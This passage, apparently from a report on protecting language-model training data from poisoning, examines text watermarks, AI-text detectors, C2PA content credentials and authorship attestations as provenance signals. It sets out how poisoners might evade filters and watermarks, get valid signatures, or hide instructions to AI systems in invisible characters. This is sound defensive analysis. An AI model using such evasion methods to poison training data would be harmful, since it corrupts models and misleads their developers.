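| Share of innocent pages wrongly flagged | Hostile pages caught | Innocent pages flagged | Innocent share of flagged pages |
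|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 225 | 9,998 | 98% |
| 0.1% | 225 | 1,000 | 82% |
| 0.01% | 225 | 100 | 31% |

At the 1% error rate, an investigator would have to read about 45 flagged pages to find each hostile one. A developer who deletes every flagged page might not mind, because the corpus shrinks by only 1% and the 25 hostile pages that remain are far fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiment. But, as with any text filter, an attacker who expects the test can compensate by writing more pages.

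### Detectors of machine-written text

An attacker who needs thousands of pages will probably have a language model write them, so a developer might look for signs of machine authorship. Hindustan Times' *Watermarking AI-generated text is getting easier* describes how companies such as Pangram and Turnitin train models on human- and machine-written text and use them to score new passages. These detectors pick up habits of phrasing. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of frequent use of the word "quietly".

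AI-text detectors can flag human writing that resembles AI output. *New AI watermarks blur the line on who wrote what* (2026), an article in the student newspaper New University, cites a 2023 Stanford study in which detectors flagged more than half of the essays by non-native English speakers. Those were early detectors, and newer ones may do better. A developer who deleted pages flagged by detectors like those in the study would remove far more text by some groups of people than by others.

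Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not separate hostile pages from harmless ones. Suppose that language models wrote 100,000 pages in a crawl of a million, including all 250 hostile ones. The detector would flag all 100,000, and only one in 400 of those would be hostile.

### How a watermark gets into the words

The company that runs a language model can watermark its text, which leaves a much clearer trace than an outsider could find in the model's style. The model writes one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random. In Anthropic's example, "The weather today was cold and" could continue with either "overcast" or "grey". A statistical watermark uses a secret key to influence many such choices.

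In a red-green scheme, the software combines the key with the last few tokens and uses the result to label half of the vocabulary green. It makes the green tokens slightly more likely, then draws the next token as usual. At the next position it labels a different half. A detector with the same key can reconstruct the labels and count the green tokens. In 200 tokens of unmarked text, about 100 should be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. A count of 130 would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 texts.

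This scheme shifts the model's word choices a little. In 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a way to avoid that. The software uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a number Z_w for each candidate token w, then picks the token with the largest value of log P_w + Z_w, where P_w is the model's probability for w. If the Z values follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model gave it. The detector recomputes the Z values and checks whether the chosen tokens had unusually high ones. A drawback is that identical prompts tend to get identical answers.

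Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method Google DeepMind published in 2024. Anthropic says the watermark's key changes only the source of randomness used to choose words, so Claude never picks a word it could not have picked without the watermark. Google compared user feedback on about 20 million Gemini responses, with and without SynthID-Text, and found no appreciable difference.

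OpenAI's textGrain lets the developer set how much the key may reduce the randomness of the model's choices. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, describe the proposed detector, which gives each token a value Y between 0 and 1. In text unrelated to the key, these values are spread evenly. The detector adds up −log(1 − Y) over the tokens. For 400 unmarked tokens, the total averages 400 and exceeds about 448 only 1% of the time. Watermarked text tends to score higher.

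Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also worked out how much editing the signal can survive. Suppose a text has n tokens, editing leaves a share n^(−p) of them watermarked, and the chance that the model picks something other than its likeliest token is about n^(−q). For very long texts, no test can detect textGrain in its basic form when p + q is above ½. Aaronson's scheme remains detectable over a wider range, as long as 2p + q is below 1. For example, with 10,000 tokens and q = 0.2, the likeliest token has a probability of about 84%. If constant factors are ignored, detecting textGrain would then require roughly 6% of the tokens to stay watermarked, against 2.5% for Aaronson's scheme.

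A statistical watermark consists of the words themselves, so it survives copying, pasting and a crawler's conversion of HTML to plain text. Some chatbots have instead inserted invisible characters between words, as signed manifests for plain text also do, but common cleaning tools strip out these characters.

### How often detection succeeds

OpenAI set textGrain's detector to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked passages, the same rate as in the first row of the table above. Desmarais's *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.'s New Rules* reports that, on answers to psychology questions, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and 95% of 400-token ones. It did much worse on mathematics, where the model has fewer words to choose from, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI To Add Invisible Watermarks To Text Generated By ChatGPT And Codex*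 (2026). The Czech article *Nevymahatelné nařízení EU*, from Lupa.cz, gives detection rates of 42% to 69% for other European languages.

Light editing makes the signal much harder to detect. In one set of 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. (ETV Bharat gives 62% for the 10% replacement.) Each token choice depends on the tokens before it, so one new word can disturb the signal at several positions. Translation or a thorough rewrite removes the signal.

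A long, unedited passage can give strong evidence, however. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Hindustan Times that even a text as short as a tweet could, with the right words, bring the chance of a false positive down to one in 10,000. In a crawl, that would mean 100 false alarms per million pages instead of 10,000. But a stricter threshold also misses more watermarked text, and OpenAI already misses a fifth of short passages with its looser threshold.

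### What European law requires for text

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its second paragraph requires providers of generative systems to mark their output, including text, so that software can detect that a machine generated or altered it. According to Search Engine Journal's *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship*, the marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically possible. The duty does not cover systems that only assist with standard editing, and the European Commission's guidelines exclude source code.

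Systems already on the market in August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking rules. Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Providers do not have to mark text their systems generated before August 2026, so most machine-written pages in older crawls will never have a watermark.

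A voluntary code of practice adds some detail. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Freshfields, a law firm, explains that signatories must watermark free-form text of more than 200 tokens. A watermark alone is enough for text, which can't carry metadata, but other media generally need more than one kind of mark. Desmarais notes that there is still no clear legal standard for how often detection has to succeed.

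Article 50 also requires publishers to visibly label machine-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and an identifiable publisher takes responsibility for it. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that Claude's watermark can appear in text that the model only proofread, which the law exempts, while a fully machine-written article can appear without a label. Anthropic replies that light proofreading often leaves too few of Claude's own words for the watermark to register. Either way, a developer can't treat a missing label as evidence that a person wrote the page.

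### What companies have deployed

Google has watermarked text from its Gemini app for some time. OpenAI had a text watermark ready years ago but held it back. In a 2024 statement reproduced in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, the company said the method was highly accurate but that people could defeat it with translation systems, among other means.

Anthropic's watermarking has the widest geographic reach. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to watermarking text from every Claude model launched since 2 August 2026, worldwide and across all its products. In November the company extended the watermark to several older models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. New University reports that the watermark works on these older models only if developers leave the sampling settings at their defaults. Some models, such as Opus 3, remain unmarked,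 according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic a régebbi modelljeire is kiterjeszti a digitális vízjel funkciót* (2026).

OpenAI announced textGrain on 5 October 2026, describing text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, apply textGrain by default only for users in the EU. Businesses that use the models through OpenAI's API can turn it on anywhere, but it is off by default.

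Anthropic offers its text detector only to regulators, journalists, researchers and certain other organisations, while OpenAI has begun with approved researchers and expert groups. Aaronson told Byrne that he was disappointed by the lack of effective tools for the public. A team building a training corpus might not qualify for access, and it would need every provider's detector, because each company has its own key. False positives would also accumulate. If ten independent detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked pages, together they would flag almost 10%.

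### From a watermark back to a writer

A watermark can show at most that a certain company's model probably produced some of the words. Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor the key contains anything about the user, and OpenAI says its watermark contains nothing about accounts, conversations or prompts. So if two pages about slugs carry Claude's watermark, a developer can't tell from the watermark whether the same person made both.

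The mark doesn't show who first wrote the text, either. A gardener who writes an honest guide in Polish and has Claude translate it will publish a fully watermarked page, because Claude chose every English word. *How good is post hoc watermarking with language model rephrasing* (2025) studies how to add a watermark to existing text by having a model reword it. One use is to help copyright owners detect whether someone has trained a model on their documents.

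A watermark also cannot reveal intent. The gardener's guide and an attacker's poison document would carry the same signal if both came from Claude. An attacker can easily avoid the watermark by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Most makers of these models have not added watermarks, and the Hindustan Times names DeepSeek as an example. The methods described here work at the step where software draws the next token, and someone who runs a model on their own computer controls that step and can leave the watermark out.

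A developer who removed watermarked pages would therefore mostly lose text from people with no reason to hide their use of a chatbot. Lupa.cz suggests better uses for the signal, such as estimating how much of the web is machine-written and tracing campaigns that publish thousands of unedited texts. Tracing campaigns could catch a poisoner who didn't edit the text, if the poisoner used a model that watermarks its output and the developer had access to its detector.

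## C2PA content credentials and their weakness for plain text

A digital signature is harder to fake than a byline or a writing style, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, publishes a format for content credentials, which are signed records of where content came from and how people edited it. Content credentials work fairly well for photographs, because a camera can store the record inside the image file, but less well for web text, because a training pipeline keeps only some of the words on a page.

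### What a credential contains

The technical name for a credential is a manifest. Suppose the gardening club that runs example.org wants to sign an article about slugs. Under the technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), the club's software builds the manifest as follows:

1. It writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the article, such as who created it, when, and with which tools. One assertion contains a hash of the article itself. C2PA calls this a hard binding.
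2. It writes a claim, which lists the assertions and gives a hash of each one.
3. It signs the claim with the signer's private key.
4. It adds the signer's certificate, in the X.509 format that secure websites also use. The certificate states who holds the key, and the authority that issued it has signed it.
5. If the club wants a trusted timestamp, the software requests one for the signature.

The signature therefore protects the article indirectly. If someone changes the article, its hash no longer matches the one in the assertion. If they update the assertion to match, it no longer matches the claim. If they update the claim too, the signature fails, and they can't make a new one without the club's key.

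A validator, the program that checks a credential, recomputes the hashes and verifies the signature. It then follows the chain of certificates from the signer up through its issuers until it reaches an authority on C2PA's trust list. A certificate from outside the list can still have a correct signature, but anyone can issue themselves a certificate in any name. C2PA keeps a separate list for timestamping authorities.

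An editor who revises the article can add a new manifest that refers to the old one, so the record can cover a series of edits by different people.

### What a valid result proves

When a validator accepts the club's article, the developer learns that whoever controlled a particular private key signed the claim, and that the hashed part of the article has not changed since. If the certificate leads back to the trust list, an authority that C2PA accepts has vouched for the name on it. A timestamp shows that the signature existed by a given time.

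The rest consists of claims by the signer. A signer might assert that Peter Moss wrote the article on 3 March 2024 without help from a language model. The signature proves that the signer made this claim, but the format doesn't test whether it is true. C2PA left such tests out on purpose. Under its guiding principles, the specification should cover only whether provenance data is well formed, belongs to the content and is free from tampering, not whether the data is good or bad.

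Nor is the name on the certificate necessarily the author's. The authorities on C2PA's trust list issue certificates to "hardware & software signers", so the name may be that of the company that makes the club's publishing software. (A credential can also name a person, at some risk to privacy.)

### Gaps in the checking

Validators don't always provide even these limited guarantees. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification, the last of which came out in April 2026. C2PA's two security claims are that a validator can detect changes to the credential and changes to the hashed part of the content, but the paper concluded that C2PA achieves neither.

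The main problem is that C2PA does not require validators to check whether a signing certificate has been revoked. Issuers can revoke a certificate if someone steals or misuses its key. A researcher showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's inspection tool still reported the signature as valid. Verifieddit, another validator that C2PA lists as conforming, reported it as invalid, but neither tool showed that the certificate had been revoked.

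Someone can also replace the timestamp, because it covers the signature but nothing in the signed data refers to it. If the new timestamp comes from an honest authority, this should only make the content look newer than it is, which is harmless for a cutoff. A validator may still display the wrong date, as Golaszewski and colleagues demonstrated with a signed image.

Signers can also exclude part of a file from the hash, for example so that someone can delete private details later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro excludes a photo's GPS location. Researchers put a false location into a signed photo, and a conforming validator displayed it without a warning.

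Finally, certificates expire. An image from the Arizona Secretary of State's trial of C2PA passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. C2PA timestamps are meant to prevent this by showing that the certificate was valid at signing, but they are optional.

Validators disagree partly because C2PA certifies them largely on what their makers report, without examining the code. According to a C2PA white paper (2025), the specifications set requirements for tools that create and verify credentials but do not define how to implement them.

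A developer can avoid many of these problems by using a stricter validator that rejects revoked certificates, treats displayed dates with caution, and accepts an excluded range only if it contains just the manifest. C2PA allows revocation to be checked only through an online query about a particular certificate, but thousands of pages may share a certificate and need only one query. The developer would also have to run the checks soon after the crawl, before certificates expire.

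### Three ways to attach a manifest to text

C2PA added support for unstructured text, meaning plain text without markup, in version 2.3 in December 2025, according to the list of changes in the online edition of its *Content Credentials*. Appendix A.7 of that version described the method. According to Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, version 2.4 has three methods for text, and A.7 now covers HTML. Encypher helped write the text methods and sells a signing service.

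| Method in version 2.4 | Where the manifest goes | What the hash covers |
|---|---|---|
| HTML (A.7) | In a script element in the page's head, or in a separate file that the head links to | The HTML file, except the script element if there is one |
| Unstructured text (A.8) | In invisible characters at the end of the text | The text without those characters, after normalisation |
| Structured text (A.9) | In a marked block inside a comment or front matter | The file's raw bytes, except the block |

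For HTML, the preferred option is a separate manifest file, and a page can have only one manifest. The hash covers menus and scripts as well as the article, so small changes anywhere on the page invalidate it. Many sites assemble each page on request and add a new advertisement or security token, either of which would change the hash. Such a site would have to serve exactly the same bytes to everyone or sign every response. A delivery network that tidies the markup would also change the hash. On a forum page, the old manifest would become invalid as soon as someone posted a reply.

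The structured method suits source code, configuration files and Markdown. The block contains either the manifest's web address or the whole manifest, encoded. *c2pa-structured-text*, a software library for this method, lists the comment styles for each language, such as lines beginning with # in Python and // in JavaScript. In Markdown, the block can also go in the front matter, the settings at the top of the file. These types of file usually stay the same byte for byte, so the method does not normalise them before hashing.

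Before these methods existed, a publisher could store the manifest separately from the text. C2PA's implementation guidance recommends a manifest repository, a searchable store of credentials, for formats that cannot contain a manifest, and gives text and XML as examples.

### One sentence with an invisible manifest

The method for unstructured text uses variation selectors. These are invisible characters that, as the Unicode Consortium's *Chapter 23* explains, allow standardised variants of other characters. For instance, a selector after a double exclamation mark determines whether it appears as ordinary text or as an emoji. Unicode has 256 selectors in two blocks, U+FE00 to U+FE0F and U+E0100 to U+E01EF. A byte also has 256 possible values, so C2PA can represent each byte of a manifest as one selector. For a byte with value b:

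- If b is between 0 and 15, the selector is U+FE00 + b.
- If b is between 16 and 255, the selector is U+E0100 + (b − 16).

The letter C, for example, is stored as byte 67. Subtracting 16 gives 51, which is 33 in hexadecimal, so the selector is U+E0133.

The signer puts the manifest in a wrapper so that software can find it. The wrapper begins with another invisible character, U+FEFF. The rest is written in selectors and contains, in order, the label "C2PATXT", a zero byte, a version number, the manifest's length and the manifest itself.

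Suppose the club signs the sentence "Beer traps catch slugs." and the manifest is 2,000 bytes long. If the length field takes four bytes, and all byte values are about equally common in the manifest, the sizes are as follows:

| Part | Characters | Bytes in UTF-8, the web's usual encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Visible sentence | 23 | 23 |
| U+FEFF | 1 | 3 |
| Label, version and length | 13 | 47 |
| Manifest | 2,000 | about 7,875 |
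| Total | 2,037 | about 7,948 |

The signed sentence looks the same on screen but takes up about 345 times as much space. The wrapper for a long article would be about the same size, so it would add much less relative to the length of the text.

The manifest contains the hash, so the hash can't cover the manifest. *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another software library, describes how version 2.4 handles this. The software removes the wrapper, converts the remaining text to a standard form called NFC, and hashes the result. It also records which bytes it left out, in this case the 7,925 bytes after the full stop. The conversion is needed because Unicode can store the same visible text in more than one way. The letter é can be a single character or an e followed by a separate accent, and NFC turns both into the single character. The binding therefore still holds if copying and pasting changes one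 form into the other.

If someone changes one letter, so that the sentence reads "Bear traps catch slugs.", a validator computes a completely different hash and reports a mismatch. The hash doesn't show which letter changed or whether the change matters. Correcting a spelling mistake would also cause a mismatch, and so would a publishing system that turned straight quotation marks into curly ones, because NFC doesn't convert them back.

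If someone removes the invisible characters instead, the original 23 bytes remain. The text no longer contains a hash to compare, so the validator reports no mismatch. No one can tell from those bytes that the club ever signed them. If a program removes only some of the selectors, the manifest will usually be shorter than its stated length, and the validator will report an error.

### The Unicode objection

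The Unicode Consortium maintains the standard that gives every character its number. In January 2026, Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, told its technical committee that C2PA uses valid characters in a non-conformant way. Under the standard, a variation selector modifies the character before it, but C2PA uses long runs of selectors that modify nothing. Constable and Hadley concede that the standard isn't entirely clear, because the section on selectors doesn't explicitly mention conformance.

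The committee had already reviewed a related idea, two control characters for declaring AI involvement in a text. Its advisers replied that such information belongs in markup, and that invisible control characters can interfere with searching and text layout. Constable and Hadley admit that this reply probably wouldn't have satisfied C2PA, which recommends placing its characters where they are unlikely to cause either problem. They suggest that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act may have made the matter urgent. They make no proposal but ask, among other things, whether Unicode and C2PA should set up a formal relationship.

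In March, *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis and Scherer, 2026) then proposed defining a variation sequence as exactly two characters, a visible base and one selector. Under the proposal, software should show any other selector as a missing glyph, the small box that usually stands for a character the font lacks. They cite security concerns because people can use misplaced invisible characters to hide information from readers or slip instructions to AI systems.

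In the club's signed sentence, the first selector follows U+FEFF, which is invisible and can't serve as a base. All 2,013 selectors would therefore count as misplaced, and a reader could see a short sentence followed by 2,013 boxes. Freytag and colleagues wanted the change in Unicode 18.0, but as of March the committee still had to ratify it. Even after ratification, the boxes would appear only in software whose makers adopted the rule.

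According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the C2PA specification recommends this method only where no other way of embedding a manifest is feasible, and web pages should use the HTML method instead. This advice suits browsers but doesn't help with training data, because text extractors discard the part of the page where the HTML method puts the manifest.

### Where the manifest and the binding get lost

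Suppose the club follows the advice and signs its article with the HTML method. A crawler that saves the full response in a WARC file keeps a manifest embedded in a script element. If the club used a separate manifest file, the WARC record of the page contains only a link to it. A team that starts from Common Crawl's plain-text WET files gets neither the manifest nor the link.

Text extraction removes the head of the page, including the script element or link that supplies the C2PA manifest. Keeping the manifest in a separate column would not solve the problem, because its hash covers the HTML file, with its menus and markup, and not just the extracted article. A validator that has only the article and the manifest will therefore report a mismatch even if no one tampered with the page.

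A manifest in a comment is a little more likely to survive. Web page extractors discard HTML comments, but a source code corpus may keep whole files, including the manifest. The binding then holds unless someone reformats the file.

Invisible characters have a better chance of passing through extraction, because a program may treat them as ordinary text. But the hash covers everything outside the wrapper, so an extractor that adds a headline or drops a caption breaks the binding. If two members of a forum post signed replies in the same thread, extraction joins them into one string with two wrappers, which Encypher lists as a validation error.

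Cleaning then often removes invisible characters. Developers have good reason to want this, because a wrapper can contain any bytes and so can hide text from human reviewers. Leaving the characters in can also cause other problems. In a signed article of 5,000 visible characters, the club's 2,014 invisible ones would make up 29% of the total, and a filter that limits the share of unusual characters might reject the article as a result. If the article passed the filter, a tokenizer that splits unfamiliar characters into bytes could turn the wrapper into almost 8,000 meaningless tokens.

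Deduplication can discard what remains. Suppose a scraper site has copied the club's article without the invisible characters. If the developer compares texts before cleaning, the copies differ and the developer keeps both. After cleaning, the copies are identical, and the developer may keep the scraper's copy and delete the record that pointed to the signed original. To prevent this, the developer would have to save the credentials of every copy before choosing one.

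C2PA offers a way to recover a lost manifest. The publisher stores the manifest in a repository and adds a soft binding, which is an approximate fingerprint of the content or a watermark in it. Anyone with the bare text can compute the fingerprint and search for the manifest. *c2pa text binding*, a library for fingerprinting text, computes a 256-bit fingerprint from sentence lengths, paragraph shape, punctuation and common function words. Two texts match if their fingerprints differ by no more than 24 bits.

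According to the library's documentation, this fingerprint still matches if words are replaced with synonyms. For the same reason, it may well still match if "safe" is replaced with "poisonous". A match can therefore lead a developer to the club's manifest but can't show that the club signed that exact text. The developer would need the original page to check the exact hash.

### Checking the raw page before extraction

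A developer can avoid most of these losses by checking credentials before extracting the text. A validator can compute the HTML hash from the WARC file. The developer would save the result in a column beside the text, along with the signer's name, the date of the check and the trust list version. Extraction and cleaning can then change the text without affecting the record.

This would work and need not take much computation, because a quick search for the manifest's marker would rule out most pages before the full check. The developer would have to start from WARC files rather than the smaller WET files. The crawler would also have to download separate manifest files when it fetched the pages, because a publisher may later move or delete them.

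A valid result applies to the raw page, but the developer ran the extractor and so can connect the result to the extracted text. Outsiders who receive only the finished corpus have to trust the developer's column. The developer could give them something to check by signing each extracted document and citing the original page as its source, much as C2PA lets an editor sign a revised image. At 2,000 bytes per manifest, this would take about 505 terabytes for the 252.6 billion documents that the Olmo 3 team started with. A list of 32-byte hashes with a single signature would protect the texts equally well and take about 8 terabytes.

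The check still applies to a whole page, so a signature on a forum thread covers the dishonest reply along with the honest ones.

### What a missing credential tells a developer

Checking the raw page ensures that the developer doesn't mistake a lost credential for one that never existed. But most pages never had one. How suspicious a missing credential should make a developer depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how often hostile and honest pages lack one. If h is the share of honest pages with a valid credential and a is the share of hostile pages with one, then

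likelihood ratio = (1 − a) / (1 − h).

A ratio of 1 means that the missing credential is no evidence either way. For a given h, the ratio is highest when attackers never sign anything (a = 0). The table assumes this and uses the same hypothetical crawl as before, in which 250 of a million pages (0.025%) are hostile. The shares in the first column are also assumptions.

| Honest pages with a credential | Likelihood ratio if a page has none | Hostile share of pages without one |
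|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.001 | 0.025% |
| 50% | 2 | 0.05% |
| 90% | 10 | 0.25% |
| 99% | 100 | 2.4% |

If one honest page in a thousand has a credential, lacking a credential raises the odds that a page is hostile by 0.1%. Removing every page without a credential would exclude all 250 hostile pages but also 99.9% of the honest ones. Even if 99% of honest publishers signed their pages, the pages without a credential would include about 40 honest ones for each hostile one.

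For current training sets, the true share must be close to or below the value in the top row. These sets draw on many years of crawls, and nearly all of the pages predate C2PA's support for unstructured text, which began in December 2025. A publisher could have used a manifest repository earlier, but a corpus that keeps only text would have no record of it. Future crawls could contain more credentials, particularly if publishing software adds them automatically, though pages that nobody maintains would still have none.

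Treating a missing credential as a warning sign would also penalise some honest writers more than others. A large newspaper can pay for signing software, but a retired gardener with a site from 2009 probably won't, and an anonymous writer may have good reason not to sign. Developers would lose more text from these people while learning very little about attackers.

### Hostile pages with valid credentials

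If a developer instead trusts pages that have a valid credential, an attacker can get one without forging a signature. They can sign a poison document truthfully, as its creator, with any signing product that accepts them as a customer. Encypher's service, for example, manages the keys and can return text that is already signed. A signing company may check its customers' identities, but that would not reveal what an article is meant to teach a model.

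An attacker could also obtain a signature through a stolen key or a flawed device, such as the Nikon camera.

The likelihood ratio for a page with a credential is a/h. While few honest pages have credentials, having one can be a bad sign. If 0.1% of honest pages in the hypothetical crawl have credentials, that is about 1,000 pages. An attacker who signed all 250 poison documents would bring the total to 1,250, and 20% of the signed pages would be hostile, compared with 0.025% of the whole crawl. Attackers have little reason to sign anything now, but that would change if developers started to favour signed pages.

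Credentials are more useful once someone has found a bad page. If an attacker signed all 250 documents with the same key, a developer who discovered one could find and remove the others. The signatures would link the documents much more strongly than a shared byline, because nobody without the key could have made them. The link would be weaker if the key belonged to a signing company, which might use the same key to sign articles for thousands of honest customers. The developer would then have to ask the company which customer had submitted each page, or discard everything it had signed.

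## Attesting that a particular person or organisation is the author

A content credential may name only the company whose software signed an article. To find out whether the gardening club published it or Peter Moss wrote it, a developer needs an attestation, a signed statement by a named party that something is true. A party can make four different claims about authorship. For each claim, the last column of the table below gives a case where that claim is true but the one in the next row is false.

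| Claim | Evidence for it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This key signed the text | A signature that matches the text and the public key | A thief may have the key |
| This organisation published it | A certificate, or a page on the club's own site, that ties the key to the club | The club's software may sign every post automatically, with nobody reading them |
| This named person stands behind it | An identity check that ties a key to Moss, and his signature on the text | Moss may have signed something a language model wrote |
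| A human composed it | A witness to the writing, or a recording of it | The text may be dishonest |

A signature doesn't support the fourth claim, because anyone can sign text pasted from a chatbot. A missing watermark doesn't support it either, because swapping a few words for synonyms can be enough to remove one, as Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* points out. A recording of keystrokes would be better evidence, though people can retype machine text.

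### Why an HTTPS visit leaves no proof

When a crawler fetches a page over HTTPS, the server presents a certificate for its domain and signs the opening messages of the connection with the matching private key. Those messages contain fresh random values, so the crawler knows it has reached a machine with the domain's key rather than a replay of an old visit. The signature doesn't cover the page, which the server sends later. The server and crawler agree on shared secret keys and use them to encrypt the page and detect tampering.

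The crawler has the same secret keys as the server, so it could have produced equally valid encrypted data for a page the server never sent. A recording of the connection can't convince anyone who doubts the crawler's operator. A developer who uses Common Crawl therefore has to trust Common Crawl's record of what example.org served.

Google developed signed HTTP exchanges so that its search service could deliver other sites' pages quickly under their original addresses. The publisher signs the page's address, its headers and a hash of its content with a special certificate for the domain. Anyone with a copy can check the signature, wherever the copy came from. Browsers accept each signature for at most seven days, so an archive would also need a trusted timestamp to show that the signature was valid at the time. Chrome has supported the format since 2019, but Firefox and Safari did not adopt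 it, which has limited its use.

HTTP message signatures, an internet standard from 2024, are more flexible. A client or server can sign chosen parts of a request or response, and can protect the page by signing a header that contains the page's hash. The standard doesn't specify whose keys to trust. Websites could use it to sign their pages, but its most visible use on the web so far is by some crawlers and AI agents, which sign their requests so that websites can recognise them.

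Both formats show at most that whoever controlled the domain's key signed the whole response.

### Identity assertions in content credentials

Since version 2.0 of C2PA's specification, the main signature in a content credential has represented a machine, usually the app or device that made the file. For people and organisations, C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* points to the specifications of the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), a separate standards group founded in 2024. Its main tool is the identity assertion, which adds a second signature. In Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft of the specification, the process works as follows:

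1. The club chooses which statements in the manifest it wants to vouch for. These must include the one with the article's hash.
2. It lists the hashes of those statements in a small record and signs the record with its own key.
3. The publishing software puts the signed record into the manifest and signs the whole manifest with the software maker's key.

A writer and an editor can each add an identity assertion, and the club can endorse Moss's assertion by including it among the statements it signs. The draft defines a signature as meaning that the signer authorised the work or took an active part in producing it, but doesn't necessarily own it. An editor who approved a ghostwritten article could therefore sign it honestly.

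Organisations sign with a certificate from a commercial authority. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, also runs a Verified News Publishers List. Its *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026) explains that the list confirms that a publisher produces journalism, without judging its quality or truth. The certificate costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars or euros a year.

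Few individuals have such a certificate, and an Instagram account can't sign anything. Perry and Scouten (2025), in *C2PA & CAWG*, describe a workaround that the group ratified in May 2025. A platform checks that a person controls particular social media accounts, or has a particular identity document, and signs a statement to that effect on the person's behalf. A developer who relies on that statement has to trust both the platform and the security of the accounts.

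The developer also has to decide which platforms to trust. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion*, the guide to an open-source library for checking these records, anyone can create an issuer's identifier and use it to assert any identity. The library therefore treats no platform as trusted until the developer lists it by name. But an unlisted issuer doesn't lower the manifest's overall result, which can still be "trusted" because of the software maker's signature. A training pipeline that saved only the overall result could record an attacker's invented horticulturist as verified, so the pipeline needs a separate column for the result of the identity check.

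Deployment has barely begun. In July 2026, IPTC knew of only one conforming commercial product with built-in support for the signed identity assertions it recommends. The users IPTC lists mostly sign pictures and video, such as France Télévisions' daily news broadcast.

### Verifiable Credentials and signed commits

A Verifiable Credential is a more general signed record, in a format standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). A horticultural society could issue one stating that Moss is a member. Moss keeps it on his phone and shows it to a website, which checks the society's signature. The website can also ask him to sign a random number, to prove that he has the credential's key and hasn't copied someone else's credential.

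The credential describes Moss, not his writing, so to attest to an article he has to sign it with the same key. The W3C published version 2.0 of the standard in 2025. Issuers use the format for things like diplomas, but rarely to sign web articles. CAWG's platform-signed records already use the format. The Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), which hosts CAWG, reports that CAWG's chairs met the W3C's working group in August to discuss closer collaboration.

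Programmers have signed text routinely for years. They keep source code in Git, a system that saves each set of changes as a "commit". A commit contains the author's name and email address, a date, the hash of the previous commit, and hashes that cover every file in the project. If the programmer signs it, anyone with the public key can check all of this years later. This works better than signing web pages because Git preserves files byte for byte.

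The name and email address in a Git commit are free text, so an unsigned commit can name anyone as its author. GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, marks a commit as "Verified" if its signature matches a key on an account that has confirmed the email address. The mark therefore identifies an account. GitHub uses its own key to sign commits made by editing files on its website. Many projects don't require signed commits.

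The signature also covers the whole project at that moment, including files that other people wrote. To find out who wrote a particular paragraph, a developer has to compare successive commits, which requires the project's full history. A training corpus that keeps only the latest version of each file no longer has that history.

### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential shows that an account belongs to a distinct human without naming that person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design in which an issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one credential.

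When Moss joins the forum, his phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that he has a valid credential from the issuer and reveals nothing else. The phone also computes a pseudonym that is unique to that forum. If he tries to open a second account, the phone computes the same pseudonym and the forum can refuse. His pseudonym is different on another site, and neither the sites nor the issuer can connect the two.

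The hard part of issuing personhood credentials is making sure that nobody enrols twice. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a study of how people would want such a system to work, describes one that relies on iris patterns. A few online services accept such credentials, but ordinary forums almost never ask for them. A credential also doesn't show that a human wrote any particular post, because its holder could let a program use their account.

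| Mechanism | Who vouches for the signer | Who can check | What they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | A certificate authority | The visitor, during the visit | The domain |
| Signed exchange | A certificate authority | Anyone with a copy | The domain and the exact response |
| HTTP message signature | Whoever the two sides agree on | Anyone with a copy and the public key | Which key signed |
| Identity assertion | A certificate authority or a platform | Anyone with the original file | An organisation's name, or a person's accounts |
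| Verifiable Credential | Any issuer, such as a society or university | Anyone the holder shows it to | The facts the holder presents |
| Signed commit | The hosting site, or nobody | Anyone with the project and the public key | A name, an email address and the changes |
| Personhood credential | An issuer that checks each person once | The site where the person opens an account | That one distinct person has the account |

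### Three kinds of attacker

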